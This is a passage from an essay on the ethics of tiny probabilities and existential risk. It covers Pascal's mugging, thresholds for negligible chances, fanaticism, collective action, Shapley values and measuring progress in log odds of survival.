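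The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases each-we dilemmas, because each person does better by her theory's standards while everyone together does worse. People who count small chances avoid this dilemma, since a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving everybody easily outweighs what each person would give up. People who ignore small chances need another way to avoid it. Kosonen suggests they consider whether the group as a whole has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

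Kosonen therefore concludes that the no difference argument fails whether or not it is reasonable to consider the group's chance rather than the individual's. If it is reasonable, Shivani should do so too, and the group working on existential risk probably has a chance above the threshold. If it isn't, the threshold leads to disaster in the asteroid case, which is a good reason to reject the threshold.

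Her figures support the first half of this claim less firmly than she suggests. She puts the joint effect of $1 billion spent on AI safety at 1 in 100,000 or better, which exceeds Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. However, that estimate assumes an AI risk of only 0.1%. At the 5% she cites as the median expert estimate, the same spending would avert 500 microdooms, or 1 in 2,000. Sempere's range for what the AI safety community has achieved runs from 0.01% to 2%, so even his lowest guess equals Buffon's threshold.

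A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's paper, objects that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the group's probability, because she should compare the options open to her and she can't choose what everyone else does. For the same reason, the commenter doubts that it matters much if a rule would be disastrous when everybody followed it.

Kosonen lists some possible answers. A group may have reasons to act, and its members may have reasons to do their part. A rule-consequentialist would ask which rule has the best results if people accept it. On evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen, so Shivani's choice matters partly as evidence of what similar people will do. All of these answers are controversial, and the commenter is right that they don't follow from comparing one's own options. This makes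 it harder to combine the threshold with ordinary utilitarianism, but it doesn't support the threshold, because a utilitarian who considers only her own options can still do her part against the asteroid if she counts her own small chance.

### One act, a lifetime or a group

Buffon's own example shows that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on the period over which it is measured. A man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has about a 31% chance of dying within ten years. He may be right to ignore the risk on a given day, but he would be foolish to ignore it when planning the next ten years.

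The same happens with a career. If 49 microdooms are spread over 10,000 working days, each day's work averts about 0.005 microdooms, a 1 in 200 million chance. On Condorcet's threshold, a researcher deciding each day whether to work would always have reason to stay at home, even though the whole career is large enough to count. On Buffon's threshold, even the whole career is negligible, but three such careers together avert about 147 microdooms, or 1 in 6,800, which is enough to count. A director would then have reason to hire three researchers, even though no individual researcher would have reason to apply.

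Monton and another defender of thresholds, Nicholas Smith, deal with the daily version by judging a person's relevantly similar choices together, so that a career isn't dismissed one day at a time. But it is hard to see why the grouping should stop at one person. If a researcher hands her project to a colleague halfway through, the project's chance of preventing a catastrophe doesn't change, yet each person's share of that chance might now fall below Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold.

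Extending the group creates new problems. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, animals or intelligent aliens, how anyone could know what choices they all face, and how similar those choices have to be. Extending the group also makes the right decision depend on distant people. Someone with a defence system should fire only if enough others have one, even though her own chance of hitting the asteroid is the same either way.

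Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that if we consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse of us would want to maximise expected value throughout. This is persuasive for a donor who supports hundreds of health projects, since her results will probably be close to the average, but less so for existential risk. Amina could make ten thousand good decisions in her career and still almost certainly not have made the difference between survival and catastrophe. Expected value is a safe guide over a series of decisions only if the series is long enough for the unlikely successes to occur.

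Grouping doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. Kosonen points out that if a vast number of people all paid him, the chance that even one of them got the happy days would still be tiny, because all their chances depend on whether he has magical powers. Each defence system, by contrast, has its own chance of hitting. Research on existential risk is somewhere in between. The researchers' chances are partly linked, because if a problem can't be solved in time, nobody working on it will succeed. But estimates of what the whole field achieves already allow for this, and most are well above even Buffon's threshold.

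### What it costs to reject fanaticism

If ignoring small probabilities causes so much trouble, is there another way to avoid fanaticism? Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way has a high price. Imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers another swap, and another. Each multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

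| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 9,206 | 10<sup>9,206</sup> | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | Less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them swaps a year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, favours the last ticket over the first. A timid theory permits refusing one of the trades, however much longer a life the new ticket offers. A non-transitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, so *A* can be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A*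 being better than *C*.

A person who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 is timid. She has to refuse the 9,206th trade, even though it would give her ten times as many years and lower her chance of getting them by only about 1 in 10 million. It is hard to see what is wrong with this trade if she was willing to make the previous 9,205.

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people on Earth would then depend on what has happened in remote galaxies. If things had gone wonderfully there long ago, the universe's total value might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add hardly any more.

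Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that on a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite good is better than the certainty of any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that fanatics would in practice have to spend their time chasing tiny chances of infinite value. Even if they were highly confident that infinite value is impossible, they couldn't be completely sure. It would also be suspiciously convenient if the chances of gaining and losing infinite value always cancelled out.

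Tarsney asks what happens to people who firmly reject fanaticism. He calls a view anti-fanatical if it requires them to prefer some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability between any two outcomes, however far apart. Suppose that someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss. There is a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and the number of lives she saves depends on which ticket wins:

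| Option | Ticket 1 wins | Ticket 2 wins | Ticket 3 wins | … | Ticket 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | … | 1,001 |
| After 1 step | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | … | 1,002 |
| After 2 steps | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | … | 1,003 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| After 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | … | 1,000 |

At each step she saves one extra life whichever ticket wins, but she also loses 1,001 lives if one particular ticket wins, a different one each time. She accepts every step because the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. At the end she saves 1,000 lives for certain, when she could have saved 1,001 for certain by doing nothing. She prefers each option to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last, so her preferences are circular. By expected value, each step is a mistake because it lowers the average number of lives saved by a thousandth,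 which adds up to one life over a thousand steps.

A smaller threshold only makes the circle longer. With a threshold of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> she might need 10<sup>15</sup> steps, and Tarsney admits that this weakens the objection, since nobody will face so many choices. His proof otherwise assumes only that any outcome could be better and that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain. Cibinel (2023) similarly concludes that ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

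None of this proves that fanaticism is right. Tarsney concludes that people who find it counterintuitive should adopt a middle view, on which reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. He admits that this intuition is the only reason he has given to prefer the middle view to fanaticism. On this view, a person can rationally have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a small shift in probability, as long as she keeps track of her past choices and avoids completing the circle. In the lottery, she could accept 999 steps and refuse the last. She would then be almost certain to save 999 lives when she could have saved 1,001, and Tarsney concedes that going this far might be unreasonable. But on the middle view, Amina could rationally choose either job.

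### Muggers, seat belts and votes

People often act on very small probabilities. In Shulman and Thornley's example, the average American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years. If a seat belt halves that risk, wearing one on a given day has about a 1 in 7 million chance of saving her life, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Over 60 years, though, the chance is about 1 in 330, which few people would call negligible.

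A vote is harder to defend in this way. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election and votes in 15 of them, her chance of ever deciding one is only 1 in 670,000. That is below Condorcet's threshold, so someone who uses it can justify voting by its effect on the result only if she considers other people's votes together with her own. Someone who multiplies the probability by the value of the outcome can justify her vote alone, because the result affects millions of people. Under the threshold, a donation to reduce existential risk also counts only when grouped with other people's donations, while a career may reduce the risk enough to count on its own.

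Tarsney thinks it is misleading to call such chances "tiny probabilities". A voter's candidate may have a 50% chance of winning without her vote, which raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, Amina's work lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.999%, and neither figure is tiny. Her chance of making the difference is tiny, but Tarsney argues that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make. Someone who especially dislikes the thought of making no difference may disagree.

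If he is right, tail discounting gives no reason to dismiss Amina's work. A 20% chance of extinction isn't in the tail, so she counts the full 10 microdooms, just as she would if she maximised expected value. Tarsney describes a stricter rule, quantile discounting, that would dismiss her contribution. A person using it compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best. If the generally worse option is better only in a small enough range of percentiles, the person ignores that range, however much better the option is there. But this rule produces the same circular preferences as in the lottery.

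Tarsney adds in a footnote that if history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. Amina might then have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe by taking the job and a 9.999% chance of causing one. Her chance of making a difference would be far above any threshold, but the same would be true if she merely took a different bus. The net reduction of 10 microdooms is what matters for her choice, and if she ignored it because it was small, she would have nothing left to guide her.

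The verdicts on the mugger and on Amina therefore depend on which rule a person adopts:

| Rule | The mugger's offer | Amina's 10 microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, with no limit on value | Accept if he promises enough | Count |
| Ignore one's own chance of making a difference if it is below 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | Ignore |
| The same, below 1 in 144,768 | Refuse | Count for the whole career, ignore day by day |
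| The same, below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Refuse if the promise is less credible than that | Count |
| Apply the threshold to the group's joint chance | Refuse | Count if the whole field's effect is above it |
| Tail discounting | Refuse | Count |
| Quantile discounting | Refuse | Ignore if the threshold is above 10 microdooms |

The two cases also differ in how large the payoff must be to justify acting. Amina doesn't need a vast payoff, since 10 microdooms are worth 82,000 lives among people already alive. Even if her estimate were a thousand times too high, the work would still save 82 lives in expectation. Pascal has no reason to pay unless the stakes are enormous, and his only evidence that they are is the stranger's word.

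Some arguments for reducing existential risk are much closer to the mugger's. Tarsney quotes a calculation in which Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future of 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives and multiplies it by a reduction in risk of 10<sup>−20</sup>, far below even Monton's threshold. Counting only people alive today, that reduction saves less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation. Someone would have to accept fanaticism, or something close to it, to spend a career on a reduction that small, but not if she thought she could avert 10 microdooms.

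## One contributor among many

Nobody reduces existential risk alone. If Amina takes the job in pandemic preparedness, her results will depend on colleagues, funders and the officials who act on her advice, so she has to decide how much of what they achieve together to count as her own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls the usual errors in such cases "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

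### Parfit's five mistakes

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of the total benefit. Suppose floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You and four others are available, but you could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If all five of you go to the mine, your equal share is 20 lives, which makes joining look better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so ten people die because you joined.

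Now suppose that only four people are available, including you, and that you could save 50 people elsewhere. If you leave, all 100 miners die, yet leaving looks better if you count only your equal share of the rescue, which is 25 lives. Parfit instead compares what happens if you join with what happens if you don't. Joining a team that already has four members saves nobody, while joining a team of three saves 100 people. It doesn't matter that each of the other three can also say that they saved 100.

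This comparison causes trouble when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither makes a difference to whether he dies. Someone who looks only at the effects of single acts must conclude that neither did anything wrong, which is another of the mistakes Parfit identifies. He says that both act wrongly because together they kill the man. The group that kills him is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. If the group didn't have to be the smallest, it could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the shooting, since the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

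Parfit also thinks it is wrong to ignore small chances when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times. He uses an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the benefit to the average American. If voting takes $10 worth of time, it is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than $5. Similarly, a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will cause a catastrophe, since a reactor has many components and runs for many days.

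The remaining mistakes are to ignore effects because they are very small or because nobody can perceive them. In Parfit's example, 1,000 wounded men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and 1,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. If everyone kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. Each pint doesn't go to a single man, since no man would go without water if one person didn't contribute. Parfit concludes that each person should pour in a pint because together they greatly relieve the men's thirst.

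*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about the philosopher Julia Nefsky's doubts about expected value, likewise separates a tiny chance of a large effect from a chance of a tiny effect. Parfit finds tiny effects harder to defend. He allows that a benefit nobody can perceive may not be a benefit, but a very small chance is still a chance. Most work on existential risk has a small chance of a very large effect, so it avoids the problem of defending tiny effects.

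### An unknown threshold

Suppose 1,000 people like Amina could contribute to a project that would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. The project succeeds only if enough of them contribute. Nobody knows how many are needed, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely.

If *k* other people contribute, the probability of success is *k* / 1,000 without Amina and (*k* + 1) / 1,000 with her. She is decisive only if the required number is exactly *k* + 1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 whatever *k* is. The expected value of her contribution is therefore

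10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 microdooms

This is also the average contribution if all 1,000 people take part and the project succeeds.

The project may turn out to have needed only 600 people. If all 1,000 contributed, no single contribution was decisive. But each person still had a good reason to contribute, because nobody knew this when they decided.

### Slack in the system

The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that Amina has no idea how close the total will be to the threshold. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know more than this. He is answering philosophers such as Shelly Kagan, who applies the threshold argument to buying chicken. If farmers raise another *T* chickens whenever sales rise by *T*, a purchase has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* more chickens to suffer, which is one chicken in expectation, however large *T* is.

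Budolfson's counterexample is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a T-shirt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more to be printed. But the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy one this month is practically zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains also have slack, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food. This slack can be small, as long as it is reliable.

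Slack can have the same effect on Amina's project. If everyone knows that it needs 700 people, and each of the other 999 tosses a coin to decide whether to join, about 500 will join. She would be decisive only if exactly 699 of them joined, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10<sup>37</sup>. Knowing more can also raise her chance. If each of the others has a 70% chance of joining, she has about a 1 in 36 chance of being decisive, 28 times the average.

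Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves thresholds further apart without removing them, and that crossing one then usually has a larger effect. A person needs detailed knowledge of both the threshold and what other people will do to conclude that her chance of crossing it is close to zero. Budolfson stipulates this knowledge in Richard's case, but even industry experts don't have it about the world's chicken farms. The mathematics of Amina's project supports Hedden. If she knows that 700 people are needed but thinks that every number of other contributors from 0 to 999 is equally likely, her chance of being decisive is again exactly 1 in 1,000.

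Hedden concedes that this can't be proved for every case. For example, voters can learn from opinion polls that an election won't be close. He also accepts that the argument would fail if someone arranged production so that sales never came near a threshold, as Richard seems to do.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies instead that slack weakens a group's reasons to act as much as an individual's. If 2,000 extra customers bought T-shirts in a month when Richard would otherwise have sold 16,000, he would still print 20,000 the next month. This reply works only for groups too small to use up the slack. With 3,000 extra customers, Richard would print more, even though no single customer would have changed how many he printed.

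Existential risk has no equivalent of an opinion poll, and researchers disagree about how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe and how much of that work other people will do. Someone who expects the field to fall far short, or to succeed with plenty to spare, should put her own chance of being decisive below the average, but she would need to be extremely confident to put it near zero. Suppose Amina is 90% sure that the total will be nowhere near the threshold and otherwise has no idea where it will fall. Her chance of being decisive is then 1 in 10,000, and her expected contribution is still 1 microdoom.

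### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

Amina and an engineer, Ben, might build a warning system for new pathogens that averts 20 microdooms but works only if both of them contribute. Each then has a counterfactual contribution of 20 microdooms, because the system would avert nothing without that person. Their contributions add up to 40 microdooms, twice as many as the system averts.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) prefers a measure from cooperative game theory. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add when people join a project one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of Amina and Ben joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 20, so each has a Shapley value of 10.

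For a project with *n* people, let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* would achieve by itself. Person *i*'s Shapley value is

Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* without *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of people in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds by joining them. This is the only measure that meets all four of these conditions: the values add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal values, someone who never adds anything gets zero, and a person's value for two projects together is the sum of her values for each.

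Sempere's other examples show how far the two measures can differ:

| Case | Counterfactual contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Newton and Leibniz both invent calculus, and either would have done so alone | Zero each | Half each |
| An organisation has one post, worth 100, and three equally good applicants | Organisation 100, each applicant 0 | Organisation 75, each applicant 8.3 |
| Ten people release a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage | Zero each | A tenth of the damage each |

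The Shapley value is a way to divide the credit or blame for a joint result. To make a choice, a person needs to know her counterfactual contribution, which is what would change if she acted differently. For example, a donor with $5,000 might be choosing between two charities. The first would use the money to save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for this anyway, and the charity can't use any more. The second would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. Splitting the credit for the three lives equally between the two donors gives her 1.5, so the first charity looks better. But giving to it saves only 0.003 extra lives in expectation, so she should choose the second.

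Sempere disagrees and recommends maximising Shapley values. He imagines 20 people who can either work on a joint project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10, for a total of 200. Each person's counterfactual contribution to the joint project is 100, so he concludes that people who maximise counterfactual value will all join it. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

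This is a problem for counterfactual reasoning only if each person expects the other 19 to join. If everyone has already committed, anyone who leaves destroys 100 to produce 10, like the rescuer who abandons the miners. If nobody has committed, joining alone achieves nothing, and the counterfactual comparison also favours the separate projects. The 20 people need to talk to each other. Parfit says that someone who has done the best she can, given what others do, may still not have done what she ought. She should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether she could persuade the other members to do so.

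Shapley values are more useful for working out what it costs to repeat a joint achievement. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life requires a charity, an evaluator to recommend it, an author to publicise it and a donor, and each spends $5,000. All four can truthfully say that their own $5,000 saved a life. But repeating all four steps to save another life would cost $20,000, the cost per life that Shapley values give. A donor can use the $5,000 figure if the other three parties are already in place, while someone who wants to build a new field from nothing should use $20,000.

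### Fear of achieving nothing

People who want to do good often want to be the ones who make the difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this can lead them to make the world worse. In their example, Evie has $1,000 to donate. She believes that reducing extinction risk has by far the greatest expected value, but her money would almost certainly achieve next to nothing there, so she is tempted to fund global health instead. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. It differs from fearing that the world will go badly, which might be a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes.

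Their main example concerns two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between two ways of saving lives. Safe saves two people for certain but also does a small amount of harm, say as bad as the loss of a tenth of a life. Risky saves either nobody or four people, with equal probability. The two risks are linked so that if both men choose Risky, one of them will save four people and the other nobody. In total, they save the equivalent of this many lives:

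| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 3.8 | 1.9 or 5.9 |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 1.9 or 5.9 | 4 |

Each man chooses between Safe, which is certain to save 1.9 lives, and Risky, which has an equal chance of saving 0 or 4. Risky saves more lives on average, but someone who hates the thought of saving nobody will choose Safe. If both men do so, they save 3.8 lives in total, when both choosing Risky would have guaranteed 4. They avoid only the risk of being the one who saves nobody.

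The loss can be much larger than 0.2 lives. A common model of risk aversion takes a person's satisfaction to be the square root of what he achieves. Rio and Renzo would then choose Safe even if its harm were as bad as losing 0.9 lives, and together they would save 2.2 lives instead of 4.

This attitude can also lead to bad choices when only one person is involved. In another example, the goodness of the world depends on a coin toss:

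| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

A and B each give the world a 50% chance of having a value of 10. Otherwise, its value is 20 with A and 25 with B, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose B. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B makes no difference if it lands on heads. With the square-root rule, a person would choose A even if B's better outcome were 39.

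Risks are rarely as perfectly opposed as Rio and Renzo's, but research can come close. If exactly one of 100 approaches to a problem will work, 100 researchers who each try a different one are certain to solve it, although 99 of them will fail. If they all dread failure enough to do safer, less valuable work instead, nobody solves the problem.

Greaves and colleagues find a similar effect when people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, which is a common reason for objecting to work on existential risk. Suppose two people each choose an urn and bet on the color of the ball drawn from it, one on black and the other on red. One urn is known to hold half black balls and half red, and a winning bet on it saves 10 lives. The other holds an unknown mixture, and a winning bet on it saves slightly more. If both people bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so they are certain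 to save more lives than if both bet on the known one. Yet each may avoid the unknown urn because she can't tell how likely she is to win.

People could reply that seeing results makes their own lives more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues answer that if this meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, seeking it in a way that works against benevolence is hardly coherent. Their answer is persuasive for someone who says she wants to do as much good as possible, but less so for a doctor who openly wants to meet the people she helps and accepts that she might do more good elsewhere.

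### Counting people who reason alike

Some people who work on AI risk suspect that the outcome is already settled, although nobody knows which way. One researcher put this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches. The researcher guessed that if humanity is on course to fail, it will survive in fewer than 1 in 2<sup>75</sup> of the branches that still contain the same people. A critic asked why anyone who believed this would work on AI safety instead of paying for bed nets. Random events affect whether a person is born, or falls ill and loses a month's work. If all the random events of a lifetime can change the probability of survival by at most 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>, that person's work can't change it by more than that either. Counting only people alive today, a change that small saves less than a trillionth of a life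 in expectation.

The researcher replied that an outcome can be physically determined and still depend on what people do. A chess game between two computers may be settled before it starts, but a program that stopped looking for good moves would lose. The researcher also agreed that random events have much more influence over decades than over the last few years, and that our choices matter because of the worlds where survival depends on them. Amina might think there is a 99% chance that nothing she does will matter and a 1% chance that her work averts 1,000 microdooms, which gives an expected contribution of 10 microdooms. That figure already allows for the chance that the outcome is settled whatever she does, so she shouldn't discount it again.

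The critic suggested another possible defence, that a person in a hopeless world might reason like people in less hopeless ones, so that her decision to work on the problem is correlated with theirs. The researcher had said of a similar idea that taking credit for a rescue by distant strangers is like a small child claiming credit for what a fireman did. The critic accepted this comparison for strangers but not for near-copies of ourselves, whose choices would be closely correlated with ours.

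Decision theorists disagree about whether to count such correlations. Evidential decision theorists do, while causal decision theorists count only what a choice causes. Suppose there are 100 similar doctors, each with a 50% chance of changing jobs if Amina does and a 45% chance if she doesn't. Her decision to change jobs is evidence that about five more of them will do so than if she stayed. If Amina and each of these doctors avert 10 microdooms, an evidential decision theorist in her place would count about 60 instead of 10.

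This may not change her decision, because five more hospitals will also lose a doctor. When harm and benefit grow in proportion, counting other people doesn't change which is larger. Counting them matters more when a project needs a minimum number of people. If it needs 700 and exactly 650 are certain to join, one more achieves nothing, but 50 more who reason alike would make it succeed. Correlation between people's decisions can also be a reason not to act, for instance when 100 donors are all drawn to a project that has room for only one. And it gives no reason to act to someone who thinks that even the whole group is powerless. If each person can change the probability of survival by only 1 in 2<sup>75</sup>, a million of them would together save less than a millionth of a present life in expectation.

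People who can communicate don't need to rely on correlation. Parfit describes a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to contribute if all the others make the same promise. If the 50 people still needed use such an agreement and can trust one another, a single refusal will make the project fail, so each has an ordinary causal reason to join. Parfit warns that unanimity is hard to get in a large group, and 50 may already be too many.

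## Measuring contributions by the log odds of survival

Percentages are a poor way to record progress for someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed, because a tiny chance of survival still rounds to 0% after it doubles. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had made the outlook this bad. He proposed measuring contributions in log odds of survival instead, and called a gain in them "dignity". A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds about one bit.

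Some readers wondered whether the post was an April Fools' joke. According to a clarification that Yudkowsky endorsed, only the title and the answer to the last question were jokes. He offered the measure partly to keep people motivated, but whether it motivates people doesn't settle whether it is a good measure.

### The logistic success curve

If *x* is the log odds of survival in bits, the probability of survival is

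*p* = 1 / (1 + 2<sup>−*x*</sup>)

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. It is almost flat at the lower left, where survival is very unlikely, steepest where *x* is 0 and survival has a probability of 50%, and almost flat again where survival is nearly certain. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in the "basement" of the curve, where even a large increase in *x* hardly raises the probability of survival. If the vertical axis shows log odds instead of probability, the curve becomes a straight line, and every bit raises the log odds by the same amount.

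One more bit changes a probability of *p* to 2*p* / (1 + *p*):

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

One bit, a doubling of the odds of survival, raises the probability of survival by at most 17.2 percentage points, from 41.4% to 58.6%. When survival is very unlikely, doubling the odds almost doubles the probability, so Yudkowsky can use the two interchangeably. They differ at higher probabilities, since an 80% chance cannot be doubled.

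Yudkowsky didn't say what number his 0% stood for. One reader couldn't tell whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001, and a colleague said he would be shocked if the estimate were as low as one in a billion. The value of each bit depends on this number, though how many bits a project adds may not. If the chance of survival is one in a thousand, doubling it averts about 1,000 microdooms and saves about 8 million present lives in expectation. If it is one in a billion, doubling it averts a thousandth of a microdoom and saves about eight.

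Speyer's speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* is motivated by this concern. Speyer argues that if the odds are so low that we need logarithms to track them, then appealing to how good the future could be is the same mistake as paying Pascal's mugger. That objection would be fair if the odds were one in a billion. At one in a thousand, however, a whole bit is a larger change than almost any career could achieve, and its value doesn't depend on an astronomical future. Speyer also doubts that the odds are so low, because a probability calculated within one's best model leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong.

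### Agreeing on progress without agreeing on the danger

One of the commenters who defended the measure was apparently Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of the wording, but liked the idea of valuing actions by log odds. He put his own estimate of the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky's at 99%. His figure is close to the 22% chance of an AI takeover that *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports for him.

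Christiano imagines a breakthrough that lets researchers make sense of what an AI system knows about the world, and that also makes other problems look easier to solve. He might then lower his estimate from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might lower his from 99% to 98%:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20% → 10% | 99% → 98% |
| Absolute reduction | 10 points | 1 point |
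| Relative reduction | 50% | about 1% |
| Odds of survival, to 1 | 4 → 9 | 0.0101 → 0.0204 |
| Gain in bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Their estimates of what the breakthrough achieved differ by a factor of ten in percentage points and a factor of fifty in relative reductions, but are almost the same in bits. Christiano thinks that this separates the question of how much a piece of work helps to solve the problem, which bits mostly capture, from the question of how likely humanity is to fail anyway. He thinks the real disagreement is about the second question.

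Another reader explained this with a combination lock in the dark, where nobody can see the number of dials. Suppose two people learn that the first digit is 3. Each digit has ten possible values, so they have made log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.32, bits of progress. If one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten, they will disagree about whether 6.64 or 29.9 bits remain. But they will agree that the chance of opening the lock with one guess is ten times higher, having risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 by the first person's estimate and from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion by the second's.

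The lock isn't a perfect illustration of log odds. If it has three dials and two digits are known, a guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Learning the last digit makes the guess certain to be right, which is a gain of 3.32 bits of information but an infinite gain in log odds. The two people agree on how many times more likely a correct guess has become. This is close to how many times the odds have multiplied when success is unlikely, but not when it is likely.

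### Research quality and the threshold for success

Why should a piece of work add the same number of bits for an optimist as for a pessimist? Another commenter suggested a model in which making AI safe requires the quality of the whole research effort to exceed some threshold *T*. Nobody knows in advance how good the effort will turn out to be. Its quality has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution, with mean *m* and spread *s*. The probability that the quality exceeds the threshold is

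*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*m* − *T*)/*s*</sup>)

Dividing this by 1 − *p* gives the odds of success:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *e*<sup>(*m* − *T*)/*s*</sup>

The log odds in base 2 are therefore

(*m* − *T*) / (*s* ln 2)

The threshold only subtracts a constant from the log odds, so each unit that research adds to the mean raises them by 1 / (*s* ln 2) bits, or about 1.44 / *s*, at any threshold.

For example, let the mean be 50 and the spread 10. An optimist who thinks the threshold is 36 gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving, while a pessimist who thinks it is 96 gives it 1%. A programme that raises the mean by 7 is worth about one bit to both, raising the optimist's estimate to 89% and the pessimist's to 2%.

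They still have to agree on the spread, and on how much the programme improves the research. If the pessimist thinks the spread is only 5, she will credit the programme with two bits. The result also depends on the logistic distribution, which the commenter assumed. With a normal distribution, a small improvement adds about twice as many bits at a 0.1% chance of success as at 50%. With a distribution whose tails are much fatter than the logistic's, it adds fewer bits at very low chances of success than near 50%. There is no data on how the quality of a whole field's work would vary if history were rerun.

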